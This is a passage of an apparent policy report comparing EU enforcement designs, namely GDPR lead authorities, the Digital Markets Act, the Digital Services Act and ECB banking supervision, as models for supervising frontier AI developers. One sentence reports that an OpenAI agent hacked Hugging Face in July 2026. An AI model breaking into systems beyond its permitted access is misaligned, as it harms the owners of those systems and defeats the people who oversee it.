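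The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia tried to stop the restart by asking the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction. The court refused on 23 May 2025, taking the preliminary view that Meta could rely on its legitimate interest in training AI. Hamburg's data protection authority had also been preparing emergency measures under Article 66, but dropped them after the ruling in favour of a common European approach. Germany therefore ended up with the same outcome as other member states, but the one-stop-shop had not guaranteed this, because a lead authority's view does not bind a civil court in another state. A different judge in Cologne could have granted the injunction and made Germany an exception.

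X was less cooperative. In the summer of 2024 it was using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot developed by its sister company xAI. In August the DPC urgently applied to the Irish High Court to stop it, the first time a lead authority had used such powers over AI. X agreed to stop the practice permanently, and the case ended in September without a ruling on whether the training had been lawful.

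In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into X's use of European users' data to train generative AI. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the DPC asked X to stop training on information about other people that Grok Bot, X's AI agent, had gathered, and that X confirmed it had suspended this too. A negotiated settlement can stop one practice quickly, but it sets no precedent for later cases.

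Other companies had plans similar to X's. On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) disclosed that several had intended to train models on private messages reached through their AI agents. After talks with the DPC, they committed not to. These commitments may be the most valuable result in the record, because they protect people who never used the agents and would not have known to complain. But the DPC did not name the companies or publish the commitments, so outsiders must trust the companies to keep them and cannot check.

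### An opinion before the cases

During Meta's pause, the DPC asked the Board for an opinion on AI models. Any national authority can request an opinion on a question that affects several states, and the Board answers for all of them. If an authority later departs from the opinion, another authority or the Commission can ask the Board for a binding decision. Authorities can therefore argue about the law before a case rather than at the end of one. An opinion also protects the lead authority, which can negotiate with a company knowing roughly what other authorities will accept.

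The Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024. It dealt with three matters:

- A model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that anyone could use the model to identify the people in its training data or extract their data through queries. Authorities have to judge this case by case.
- A developer can rely on its legitimate interests, without asking for consent, if the interest is lawful and specific, the processing is necessary and people's rights do not outweigh it. What people could reasonably expect matters here, as do safeguards such as an easy way to object.
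- If a developer trained a model unlawfully, the breach can also affect whether using the model is lawful. Authorities can impose fines or restrictions and, in serious cases, order the developer to erase the dataset or the model itself. If the model is truly anonymous, its later use may fall outside the GDPR.

The Board's opinion settled that legitimate interests can justify training in some cases, and the Cologne court reached a compatible view five months later. But the opinion requires a case-by-case assessment, so the 27 national authorities can still reach different conclusions. According to PPC Land, a March 2026 comparison of 19 guidelines and regulatory actions found apparent consensus but deep disagreement about the legal basis for training. The Board also left out special categories of data, such as health information, and the DPC was still negotiating with companies about these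 in December 2026.

Opinions of this kind can strongly influence court rulings. In OpenAI's case, the court ruled against the Garante because of the Board's 2019 opinion, even though that opinion was not binding law.

### Two supervisors for Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people, and many used it to make them appear undressed. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of sexual images of children at 23,000 or more. The European Commission enforces the systemic-risk rules of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online content, against the largest platforms. X therefore had two supervisors in this case, the Commission under the DSA and the DPC under the GDPR.

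On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation, mainly into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform and whether it had sent the Commission a risk report before doing so (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). On 16 February the DPC notified X of an inquiry, which it announced the next day, into whether X had processed people's images lawfully, designed the service with data protection in mind and carried out an impact assessment (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The DPC had been in contact with X since the first press reports.

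The two cases rest on different laws but overlap. Both concern whether X examined the risks before launch, so X's staff will explain the same product decisions to officials in Brussels and Dublin. Having two supervisors has some benefit. The DSA covers harm to society that involves no personal data, the GDPR gives rights to the people in the pictures, and one supervisor may find a failure the other misses. But neither law clearly puts one body in charge of Grok, and the two decisions could impose different remedies.

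A central enforcer did not prevent the problem. Vergnolle found that X never mentioned Grok in its three annual risk reports to the Commission, although Grok was part of the platform. In one report, X also classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". X had decided for itself what to assess. The Commission had not announced a decision by 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it opened the case.

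### Speed, durability and uniformity

| Case | Lead authority | First formal action or agreed pause | Time taken | Area covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's launch | None | Italian order, 30 March 2023 | 120 days after launch, 10 after the data breach | Italy |
| Meta's training on posts | Ireland | Agreed pause, June 2024 | Before training began | EU/EEA |
| X's training of Grok | Ireland | Court application, August 2024 | About three months after X began | EU/EEA |
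| Grok's sexualised images | Ireland | Inquiry, 16 February 2026 | Weeks after the first reports | EU/EEA |

On these figures, a lead authority was no slower to act. However, Meta's plans were public and the DPC already knew the company, whereas ChatGPT was released without warning by a developer few regulators had dealt with. The comparison also favours the system without a lead authority, because 120 days is the time taken by the quickest of about 30 authorities that could have restricted ChatGPT, and most of them never did.

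Having a lead authority in another country does not rule out a national intervention like Italy's. Under Article 66 of the GDPR, the Garante could probably have imposed a temporary ban in 2023 even if OpenAI had already been established in Dublin. Such bans are limited to three months, and OpenAI made its main changes within one month.

No fine for training a generative model has survived in court under either arrangement. The Garante's fine failed over the authority's legal competence to act. The DPC's results have lasted better, mainly because they are agreements that the companies had no reason to challenge. Even a fine from an undisputed lead authority can be annulled. In March 2026 Luxembourg's Administrative Court annulled the 2021 fine on Amazon, in a case unrelated to AI, because the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. The court largely upheld the finding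 that Amazon had broken the law.

The clearest difference between national decisions and those made through a lead authority is how uniformly they applied. Italians lost ChatGPT for four weeks while people in neighbouring countries went on using it, and Italy still bans DeepSeek's chatbot. Meta's pause and the commitments on private messages applied across the EU and EEA. But a lead authority's mistakes also apply across countries. If the DPC had accepted Meta's original plan, only a German court or an emergency procedure could have stopped the training, even in one country.

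There are too few cases to show that the choice of supervisor caused any of this. Regulators learned a lot between 2023 and 2026, and the political climate turned against strict regulation. These changes could also explain why formal decisions largely stopped after OpenAI moved to Ireland. Investigations of AI developers may be slow under any supervisor. Canada has no one-stop-shop, yet its regulators took until May 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's launch, to publish their finding that it had collected personal data without valid consent.

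The cases reveal even less about how authorities would handle catastrophic risk, because the GDPR does not address it. The law governs what a developer may do with information about people, so a developer could satisfy all of the DPC's demands and still release a model that can help someone make a weapon and break into a computer network. When OpenAI's agent hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a data protection authority could have investigated whether personal data had leaked, but the GDPR gave it no power to examine whether the agent was safe to release.

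## Digital markets: the European Commission as sole enforcer

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which has applied since 2 May 2023, regulates competition between online platforms through the kind of central enforcer that Viviane Reding wanted for data protection. The European Commission decides which companies the law covers, tells them how to comply and fines them if they don't, regardless of which country their European office is in.

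The law is meant to stop the largest platforms, known as gatekeepers, from exploiting their position between businesses and customers. By April 2026 the Commission had designated seven. Six have American parent companies (Google's owner Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, Meta and Microsoft), and the seventh is ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. The Commission is therefore mostly a host supervisor here, as it is for frontier AI developers.

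### How a company becomes a gatekeeper

The Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper for particular services, such as a search engine, an app store or an operating system. The seven gatekeepers had 23 designated services at the time of the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), its first assessment of how the DMA was working.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which contains the detailed evidence for that review, gives the size thresholds. The company must have had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last financial year. The service must also have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years. Companies check for themselves whether they meet these thresholds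 and notify the Commission if they do.

A company above the thresholds can still argue that its service is not an important gateway between businesses and customers. The Commission had received 15 such rebuttals by April 2026. It accepted seven outright, rejected three and investigated the other five further. For example, it agreed to leave out Gmail and Outlook.com, partly because email runs on open standards.

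The Commission can also designate a service that falls short of the thresholds, as it did with the iPad's operating system in April 2024. In December 2026 it used this power to designate Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, the first cloud computing services under the DMA. Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers* reports that the Commission considered how hard customers find it to switch providers, as well as size. The investigations took just over a year, and the companies have six months to comply, according to Euronews' *EU brings Amazon and Microsoft cloud services under Big Tech rules* (2026).

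Generative AI fits these rules poorly. The law has no category for AI models, and by April 2026 no company had submitted a notification under the nearest one, virtual assistants. Some respondents to the Commission's consultation complained that a three-year test is too slow for AI services. The Commission could designate an AI service after an investigation. If the company's position was not yet entrenched, the Commission could impose only some of the obligations, but by April it had never done so. A supervisor of frontier developers would need an entry test based on something that changes as fast as the models do, such as their capabilities or the computing power used in training.

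### From obligations to fines

Six months after designation, the company must comply with a fixed list of obligations. For example, it must not combine people's data across its services without their consent, or rank its own services above those of rivals. Every year it sends the Commission a compliance report and publishes a summary. The Commission also holds public workshops where competitors and consumer groups can question the companies. The 2025 round, which covered six gatekeepers, attracted 1,800 registrations. Employees can report breaches anonymously, and the Commission received 152 submissions through this channel in about two years.

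The Commission does most of its DMA work through what it calls "regulatory dialogue", ongoing talks in which officials tell a gatekeeper how they read the rules and press it to change its plans. These talks began in November 2022, ten months before it designated the first gatekeepers. They are supervision rather than enforcement, and outsiders see little of them. The Commission admits that gatekeepers often announce improvements without mentioning that the DMA required them.

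If talks are not enough, the Commission can open specification proceedings, which end in a binding decision setting out what the company must do. It must finish within six months and publish its proposed measures for comment. It cannot impose a fine in these proceedings. Gatekeepers can also ask for such a decision. Several complained that the rules were unclear, but none had asked for one by April 2026, perhaps because they preferred unclear rules to a detailed order.

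The Commission opens non-compliance proceedings against companies it suspects of breaking the rules. Officials investigate and send the company their preliminary findings, and the company can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover and sets the Commission the aim of deciding each case within 12 months of opening it.

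### What national authorities can still do

Article 37 of the DMA requires the Commission and the member states to coordinate their enforcement. Under Article 38, a national competition authority can investigate a suspected breach on its own territory if national law gives it the power and it first informs the Commission in writing. It must stop if the Commission opens a case. It reports its findings to the Commission, and only the Commission can decide whether there was a breach. This resembles the split between local fact-finding and central decisions in Repullo's model, except that national authorities can choose whether to take part.

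Several national authorities have sent companies information requests about possible breaches of the DMA or lent experts to the Commission's case teams. *European Commission designates Microsoft and Amazon cloud services as gatekeepers under DMA* (Kitson, 2026) describes the cloud inquiry as a joint investigation with the Dutch competition authority. A committee of national officials also assists with formal decisions, including fines. But national officials cannot easily spot gaps in the Commission's questions to a company such as Apple if they do not know what it has already asked. Several national authorities have told the Commission that they would like earlier and fuller information about its talks with gatekeepers.

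The DMA leaves national competition law in force, even where that law puts further obligations on a gatekeeper. Germany makes full use of this freedom. Since January 2021, section 19a of its competition act has allowed the federal competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, to prohibit certain practices by companies of "paramount significance" across markets. In October 2023 the authority accepted commitments from Google to give users more control over how it combines their data. The commitments cover Google services outside the DMA's list, and terms that appear in both the German decision and the DMA have the same meaning. In this case national and central rules filled each other's gaps, but they might not always do so. By April 2026 national authorities had notified the Commission of ten investigations into gatekeepers under their own competition laws and seven plans to impose measures.

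National courts can apply the DMA too. In August 2025, in a case brought by a German email provider, a court in Mainz ordered Alphabet to stop requiring people to use Gmail when they set up an Android phone. The Cologne court that refused to stop Meta's AI training in May 2025 also considered a DMA claim. By April 2026 the Commission knew of nearly ten such lawsuits, in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Poland. Alphabet worries that they will undermine uniform rules. That is a real risk, but a local court may be the only remedy for a business that the Commission has no time to help.

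The Commission's work also overlaps with data protection. It has been discussing with gatekeepers how the DMA's ban on combining personal data without consent applies to training AI models, while Ireland's Data Protection Commission negotiates with some of the same companies about training data under the GDPR. The Commission and the European Data Protection Board planned to publish joint guidelines on the two laws by the end of 2026.

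### Two years of cases

By April 2026 the Commission had opened seven non-compliance proceedings. It opened five of them on the same day, less than three weeks after the obligations took effect.

| Case | Opened | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple: limits on telling app users about cheaper offers elsewhere | 25 March 2024 | €500 million fine, April 2025 | 13 months |
| Meta: a choice between consent to data combination and a paid subscription | 25 March 2024 | €200 million fine, April 2025 | 13 months |
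| Apple: users' choice of browser and default apps | 25 March 2024 | Closed after Apple made changes, April 2025 | 13 months |
| Google: favouring its own services in search | 25 March 2024 | €460 million fine, July 2026 | 28 months |
| Google: limits on telling app users about cheaper offers elsewhere | 25 March 2024 | €430 million fine, July 2026 | 28 months |
| Apple: terms for apps from outside its App Store | 24 June 2024 | Still open in April 2026 | 22 months by then |
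| Google: demotion of media publishers in search | 13 November 2025 | Still open in April 2026 | 5 months by then |

None of the five completed cases met the 12-month aim. Three missed it by a month, and the two against Google took more than twice as long. Missing the aim has no legal consequence, and the Commission rejected requests to make it binding. The fines were also far below the maximum. *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the amounts for Apple and Meta, which bring the total for the five cases to €1.59 billion. Google's €890 million is less than 0.3% of Alphabet's annual revenue.

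According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), officials sent Google their preliminary findings on 19 March 2025, just under a year into the investigation. Google spent the other 16 months examining the file, replying and negotiating. It used part of that time to test new ways of displaying its own shopping, hotel and flight results, which the Commission called substantial progress. The delay therefore did some good, although rival services remained at a disadvantage in the meantime. McNeil (2026) reports in *EU strikes Google with $1 billion fine in major crackdown* that President Trump was threatening retaliation when the Commission made its decision.

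The Irish WhatsApp inquiry took 32 months to reach a fine, so the Commission was much faster in its quickest cases but only slightly faster in its slowest. The Commission's earlier competition case against Google is a better comparison. It opened the case in November 2010 over Google favouring its own shopping service in search results, and fined the company in June 2017, more than six and a half years later. In 2024 the enforcer, the company and much of the conduct were the same, but the law had changed. Under ordinary competition law the Commission had to show that Google dominated a market and that its conduct harmed competition there, whereas under the DMA it only has to show that a designated company broke a listed rule. The faster pace is therefore probably due more to how legislators wrote the obligations than to central enforcement, which was already in place in 2010.

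Specification decisions have been faster still. The Commission opened two sets of proceedings on 27 January 2026 to specify Google's duties, and issued both decisions on 16 July, within the six-month limit. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that Google must give rival AI assistants the same access to Android features as its own, and share search data with competitors, including AI chatbots that offer search. Data sharing must start in January 2027. Users will notice the Android changes from July 2027, 18 months after the proceedings began, which is longer than the Commission took to fine Apple and Meta. But the companies know exactly what they have to build, and officials did not first have to prove a breach. Specification may be the DMA's most useful tool for setting technical requirements for AI developers.

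### Whether the companies changed

The review contains some good evidence that the DMA changed gatekeepers' conduct. Gatekeepers now ask users before combining their data across services. For some of these companies more than 45% of users refuse, and on some consent screens 90% do. Many of these people had no such choice before the DMA, so the law changed what happened to their data. Other messaging services can now connect to WhatsApp, and more than 40 companies have built products on the new rights to transfer data. Providers of smaller browsers report a surge in use since phones began to show a choice of browser.

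Meta is the clearest case of a formal decision leading to a change. After the April 2025 fine and further talks, Meta began offering Facebook and Instagram users a free version with less personalised advertising in January 2026. The Commission has not yet assessed how it works in practice. Apple changed how users choose browsers and default apps before the Commission made any finding against it, and the Commission closed that case.

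It is harder to tell whether markets have become more competitive. The review lists new options and new entrants, but contains little on prices or on whether the gatekeepers have become less dominant. The Commission was also reviewing its own work, and it relied heavily on its own monitoring and on reports from the gatekeepers, although several respondents called those reports self-serving. It concluded that the law had had a positive impact across all its obligations and did not need to change. But one reason given in the staff document for not changing the law is that "the factual basis is too limited", which should also limit confidence in the finding of success. The next review is due in 2029.

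Consumer groups think the Commission is too patient. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) sent it evidence of suspected breaches between June 2025 and June 2026. BEUC's *Cosmetic compliance* (2026), which summarises that evidence, argues that six of the gatekeepers "still likely breach the DMA far too often". These are a campaign group's allegations rather than findings, but they cover a later period than most of the review's evidence, and the Commission itself acknowledges that some gatekeepers' approaches may delay or limit compliance.

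Some gatekeepers want the law abolished or substantially rewritten. They and their trade associations object to its cost, suspect that legislators set the thresholds to catch companies from certain countries, and want the safeguards used in competition cases, such as oral hearings. Companies have also withheld products from Europeans, which Euronews' *The EU's DMA* (2026) lists as a drawback alongside the fines and the "unclear benefits". In June 2024 Apple announced that it would withhold Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, from EU users that year because of the DMA. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such a decision reflects a real engineering problem or a bargaining tactic. A frontier developer could make the same threat with a new model, and a central supervisor would have to respond for the whole EU. However, a company can more easily withhold a product from one small country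 than from all 27 member states.

The criticisms from both sides are compatible with the Commission's evidence. Gatekeepers have visibly changed their products, but they have often done the least they thought the Commission would accept, and some changes have made their services less convenient.

### Decisions in court

Only the EU courts hear challenges to the Commission's DMA decisions, so companies cannot play two court systems off against each other as they can in data protection. A lawsuit does not suspend a decision, so the gatekeepers had to start complying in March 2024 while their challenges were pending.

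The Commission has mostly won in court so far. ByteDance lost its challenge in July 2024 and appealed to the Court of Justice. On 8 July 2026 the General Court dismissed Apple's case about the App Store and the iOS operating system, and ruled Apple's actions over iMessage inadmissible (Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026)).

On 3 June 2026, the General Court of the European Union upheld the designation of Meta's Messenger but annulled that of Marketplace, Facebook's service for buying and selling goods. According to the court's press release on the judgment, *Digital Markets Act* (2026), Meta had limited the number of listings per user on 31 July 2023, five weeks before the designation. The change eliminated the criterion that the Commission had used to identify business users. The Commission relied on figures for the previous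 three years and did not properly explain why the change made no difference.

The Commission called the effect of the annulment "limited" (Agence Europe, *European Commission expects "limited" impact following cancellation of Meta's designation as gatekeeper*, 2026) because it had already withdrawn the designation in April 2025, when Marketplace no longer had enough business users. But by then Meta had spent about 13 months under obligations that rested on an unlawful decision, and it waited 33 months for the judgment. The error would be easy to repeat with AI, where a developer can change a product in weeks and a supervisor's information soon goes out of date.

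These judgments all concern which companies are gatekeepers. By April 2026, no court had ruled on a DMA fine. Meta's challenge, filed in July 2025, raises questions about the rights of the accused company that also matter for the other cases. Until the courts answer them, the Commission's DMA fines are no better tested in court than most of Ireland's data protection fines.

### The Digital Services Act: a division by size

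The Digital Services Act (DSA), the law behind the Commission's Grok investigation, combines a central enforcer with national ones. Its systemic-risk rules, which only the Commission can enforce, apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission and national authorities share enforcement of these companies' other duties. For smaller platforms, the member state where they are established leads enforcement through its "digital services coordinator".

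Under this division, scarce experts work on the services with the widest reach, while small platforms have a regulator that knows their language and market. The division also depends on 27 governments each setting up that regulator, which they had to do by February 2024. In May 2025 the Commission took Czechia, Cyprus, Poland, Portugal and Spain to the Court of Justice because they had not appointed a coordinator or had not given it the necessary powers.

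The Commission has not been fast either. It opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act, against X, on 18 December 2023 and imposed the law's first fine, of €120 million, almost two years later, on 5 December 2025. It found that X's blue check marks misled users about which accounts were verified, that its public archive of advertisements was inadequate and that it obstructed researchers' access to data. These are breaches of transparency rules, which are easier to prove than a failure to control risk. The Commission left the harder part of the case, about illegal content and the manipulation of information, for later.

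The Commission got a much quicker result from TikTok in 2024. The company had launched a version of its app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first assessing whether it might be addictive, especially for children. On 22 April the Commission opened a case and threatened to suspend the rewards across the EU. TikTok suspended them itself two days later, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them permanently.

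## Banking: a central supervisor working through national staff

The European Central Bank (ECB) has worked with national authorities every day since the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM) began on 4 November 2014, whereas the European Commission enforces the Digital Markets Act with occasional help from national authorities. Joint teams of ECB and national staff monitor each significant bank all year round, whether or not anyone suspects a breach.

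### Why the ECB took over

Before 2014 each country supervised its own banks, and the financial crisis exposed two problems with this. The first was leniency. Beck, Todorov and Wagner found evidence from this period that supervisors favoured their own country's shareholders and creditors. A supervisor that forced a bank to admit its losses might also leave its own government to pay for a rescue.

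The preamble to the law that set up the SSM, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 1024/2013* (2013), calls for supervision "unfettered by other, non-prudential considerations", meaning considerations other than a bank's safety and soundness. It also concludes that "mere coordination" between national supervisors had not been enough. The regulation does not accuse those supervisors of leniency, which is unsurprising because their own governments had to approve the text.

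The second problem was the cost of rescuing banks. A large bank's home state usually paid, which strained its public finances. Doubts about the state's debt then weakened its banks further. In June 2012 euro-area leaders agreed that the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), their joint rescue fund, could put money directly into banks once an effective single supervisor existed. Governments that might have to pay for another country's banks had a reason not to leave the supervision of those banks to that country.

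### The examination of 130 banks

Before the ECB took over supervision, it and the national authorities spent a year examining the 130 largest banks, which held 82% of the euro area's banking assets. More than 6,000 people took part, and they checked the loans of 119,000 borrowers to see whether the banks had valued their assets properly at the end of 2013. A stress test then estimated how much capital each bank would have left after a severe downturn. To pass, a bank needed best-quality capital above 8% of its risk-weighted assets (assets counted according to how risky they are) in normal conditions and above 5.5% in the downturn.

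The ECB (2014) found that 25 banks were short of capital by a total of €25 billion. Nine were Italian, three Greek and three Cypriot, according to Mondaq's *ECB comprehensive assessment results announced* (2014). Twelve of the 25 had already covered their shortfalls during 2014, and the others had up to nine months to do so.

The shortfall was small for banks with assets of €22 trillion, partly because they had prepared. Between July 2013, when the examination was announced, and the publication of its results, the 30 largest banks strengthened their balance sheets by more than €200 billion, including €60 billion of new capital. They would probably have done some of this anyway, but the prospect of a new examiner may have done more to strengthen them than the examination itself.

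The figures on bad loans are more informative about national supervision. When the examiners applied one definition of "non-performing" everywhere, they added €136 billion of loans and similar exposures to the banks' own count, raising the total by 18% to €879 billion. Some of the increase came from differences in national definitions rather than lenient supervision. The ECB also had reason to be strict, because it would soon have to deal with any bad loans it missed.

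### Which banks the ECB supervises

A bank counts as less significant, and stays under direct national supervision, unless it meets at least one of these criteria:

- **Size:** its total assets exceed €30 billion.
- **Weight in the national economy:** its assets exceed 20% of its home country's GDP and are not below €5 billion. The ECB can also confirm a national authority's view that a bank matters to the domestic economy.
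- **Cross-border activity:** it has subsidiaries in more than one participating country, and more than 20% of its assets or liabilities are cross-border. Croatian National Bank's *What makes a bank a significant institution?* (2020) adds that its total assets must exceed €5 billion.
- **Public rescue:** it has requested or received direct aid from the ESM or its predecessor.
- **National rank:** it is one of the three most significant banks in its country.

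Lindal, an invented bank, has assets of €12 billion and is based in a euro-area country with a GDP of €80 billion. It is too small for the size test, and its assets equal only 15% of GDP. It ranks fourth in its country and has never asked for a rescue. But its subsidiaries in two other euro-area countries hold €3 billion, or 25% of its assets, so the ECB can classify it as significant. If they held only €2 billion (17%), and its cross-border liabilities were also below 20%, Lindal would stay with its national authority. In a country with a GDP of €50 billion, it would qualify as significant even without foreign business, because its assets would equal 24% of GDP.

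The ECB repeats the assessment every year, and after mergers and takeovers. In June 2026, for example, it began supervising the holding company Creditas after Creditas bought control of the Maltese bank MeDirect (ECB's *Changes to the list of significant supervised entities from last update* (2026)). At the start of 2026 the ECB directly supervised 112 banking groups (ECB's *Significance Assessment* (2025)). In the third quarter of 2025, 16 of the 111 significant banks in its statistics had assets below €30 billion (ECB (2025)), so about one in seven counted as significant for a reason other than its current size.

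### Oversight of smaller banks

In its annual report on supervision, the ECB (2026) counts 1,828 less significant banks, which together hold about 15% of banking assets. Of these banks, 77% are in Germany and Austria. National authorities supervise less significant banks day to day and make most decisions about them. But the ECB grants and withdraws the licences of all banks and decides whether a buyer may acquire a large stake in one.

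The ECB also oversees how national authorities supervise smaller banks. It issues guidelines and general instructions, and national authorities have to notify it of important procedures and send it their most important draft decisions for comment. In December 2025, after bad loans had been rising at smaller banks, the ECB issued a guideline on how national authorities should deal with old bad loans. It can also demand information from a small bank or inspect the bank directly.

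The ECB can take over the supervision of a smaller bank at any time if it considers this necessary to ensure consistently high standards. It must consult the national authority first, unless that authority asked it to step in. The ECB used this power to supervise the European holding company of Revolut, the app-based bank, until the company's assets passed €5 billion and 20% of Lithuania's GDP. When another Lithuanian bank, Artea, stopped counting as one of the country's three most significant, the ECB used the same power to continue supervising it.

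The ECB can take over supervision of a bank from a national authority. Even if it rarely does so, this power gives national authorities a reason to listen to the ECB. The European Data Protection Board can order Ireland's regulator to investigate further, but it cannot take over a case.

### The Landeskreditbank judgment

None of the criteria measures how risky a bank is. Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg, a German bank owned by the state of Baden-Württemberg, challenged the ECB's September 2014 decision to classify it as significant. Its assets exceeded €30 billion, but it argued that it was so low-risk that supervision by the German authorities was enough. It relied on an exception that lets a large bank stay under national supervision in "particular circumstances".

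An internal ECB review panel and then the EU's General Court rejected the bank's case. On 8 May 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed its appeal in *Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg* (2019). To use the exception, a bank must show that national authorities would achieve the Regulation's aims better than the ECB; showing that they would do equally well is not enough. The judges reasoned that the legislators had already weighed central against national supervision when they wrote the criteria, so the ECB did not have to do so again for each bank. Otherwise, any large bank that preferred its national supervisor could have gone to court over whether that supervisor was good enough.

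The Court also held that the Regulation makes the ECB "exclusively competent" for the listed tasks at all banks. National authorities that supervise smaller banks are therefore carrying out the ECB's tasks under its control, which the Court called "decentralised implementation". The Court rejected Landeskreditbank's argument that the Regulation gave the ECB power only over significant banks and left the others to the member states.

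Anzini (2019), in *What Role is left for National Authorities within the Single Supervisory Mechanism*, finds this unconvincing because banking supervision is an integral part of internal market policy, where the EU treaties divide power between the Union and its member states. The objection matters for future disputes about what the ECB may take over, but it has little effect on daily supervision because national authorities still supervise most banks. The EU courts have also kept to their view, and the European Parliament's *10 years of Banking Union case law* (2024) found that their judgments had consistently reinforced the ECB's role.

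### A year of supervision

Under the ECB's framework regulation (reproduced in the legal database Better Regulation's *Article 3 Joint supervisory teams*, 2014), each significant bank has a joint supervisory team. An ECB employee coordinates the team, which also includes one or more national sub-coordinators and a group of experts. According to the ECB, the coordinator generally comes from a different country than the bank. If the ECB began supervising Lindal, the team would include staff from Lindal's home authority and from the countries where it has subsidiaries.

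National authorities choose the members they send, but the ECB can require changes. It can also ask for staff from other countries to join national supervisory teams, which the Regulation's preamble calls a form of "peer control". These rules partly address the concern from Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez's model that national staff may investigate less thoroughly. The coordinator of a German bank's team has no career in Germany to protect, but many of the people who know the bank best still work for the German authorities.

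The team plans each year around the ECB's supervisory priorities and the bank's own risks, and gives the bank a simplified plan before the year starts. Larger and riskier banks get more attention. The bank regularly sends data in set formats on matters such as its capital, loans and access to cash. Bad data is a persistent problem because banks misread the requirements or have poor IT systems. The ECB therefore makes each bank's management sign a yearly statement accepting responsibility for the quality of the bank's data.

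Inspections let supervisors check these figures at the bank itself. The ECB launched 163 inspections in 2025, including 40 on credit risk, 31 on internal governance and 22 on IT. Inspectors can enter a bank's premises, copy its records and question its staff, sometimes without warning. If national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the ECB's decision is genuine and that any coercion is not arbitrary or excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary.

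The ECB also opened 77 investigations into internal models, which some banks use to calculate how much capital they need. More than 90% started with a request from the bank, usually for approval of a change. The investigations produced an average of 16 findings each, almost half of them serious. Together, inspections and model investigations led to almost 63% of the new measures that the ECB asked banks to take in 2025.

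The team uses this work in its annual review, the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP), which assesses the bank's finances, management and controls and gives it an overall score. Lower scores are better, and the average in 2025 was 2.5. The team no longer examines everything each year, because a multi-year plan lets it leave stable areas for later. The review also uses the results of stress tests, which the ECB and the European Banking Authority, an EU agency, ran on 96 banks in 2025.

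The main result of the SREP is a capital requirement specific to the bank, on top of the minimum for all banks. The median requirement for 2026 is 2.3% of risk-weighted assets. At that rate, Lindal would need an extra €184 million of capital if it had €8 billion of risk-weighted assets. The ECB can also recommend a further buffer, which averaged 1.1% in 2025. Riskier banks need more capital, so a bank has a financial reason to fix its problems even if it has broken no rule.

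### From recommendation to penalty

Supervisors usually start with a recommendation or a requirement to fix a weakness by a deadline. The ECB can act before a breach if a bank is likely to break the rules within 12 months or if its risk controls are inadequate. It can then demand more capital, stop the bank from paying dividends, limit bonuses, restrict parts of its business or remove unsuitable directors. As a last resort, it can withdraw the bank's licence in the cases that EU law sets out.

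The ECB sometimes influences senior bank appointments without formally refusing a candidate. It vets appointments to significant banks' boards and certain other senior posts, and handled 1,672 such procedures in 2025. In 30 cases, the bank withdrew its candidate after the ECB signalled serious concerns.

If a bank misses a deadline, the ECB can make it pay a penalty for each day of delay. In 2025 one bank owed €187,650 because it was late in strengthening how it identified climate and environmental risks. The ECB can also fine a bank for past breaches of directly applicable EU law, up to 10% of its annual turnover or twice the profit it made or the loss it avoided through the breach. It imposed five such fines in 2025, totalling €8.6 million. Four were for breaching ECB decisions on internal models, and one was for miscalculated figures in a bank's reports.

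These are small sums for banks with combined assets of €26 trillion, and much smaller than the Commission's fines under the Digital Markets Act. But a capital requirement can cost a bank more than a fine does, so small fines do not show that the ECB is lenient. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether supervisors escalate soon enough, because they see the fines and capital requirements but little of the supervisors' correspondence with banks. The ECB itself was still developing indicators of whether its supervision works.

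### How the ECB adopts a decision

Before the ECB takes a decision against a bank, the bank has the right to see the file and respond, except in emergencies. The Supervisory Board then prepares a complete draft decision. Its 27 voting members are a chair, a vice-chair, four other ECB representatives and one member for each of the 21 participating countries. The board normally decides by simple majority, and its members must act in the interest of the whole Union. National members can therefore outvote the other six if they act together, but a bank's home authority cannot block a decision by itself.

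The draft goes to the Governing Council, which consists of the ECB's six-member Executive Board and the heads of the euro area's national central banks. It counts as adopted unless the Governing Council objects within at most ten working days, or 48 hours in an emergency. The Council must give written reasons for any objection. In 2025 the ECB took 1,154 supervisory decisions in this way. Senior ECB staff took another 1,395 under delegated powers. Without that delegation, the two bodies would have had to deal with every routine appointment.

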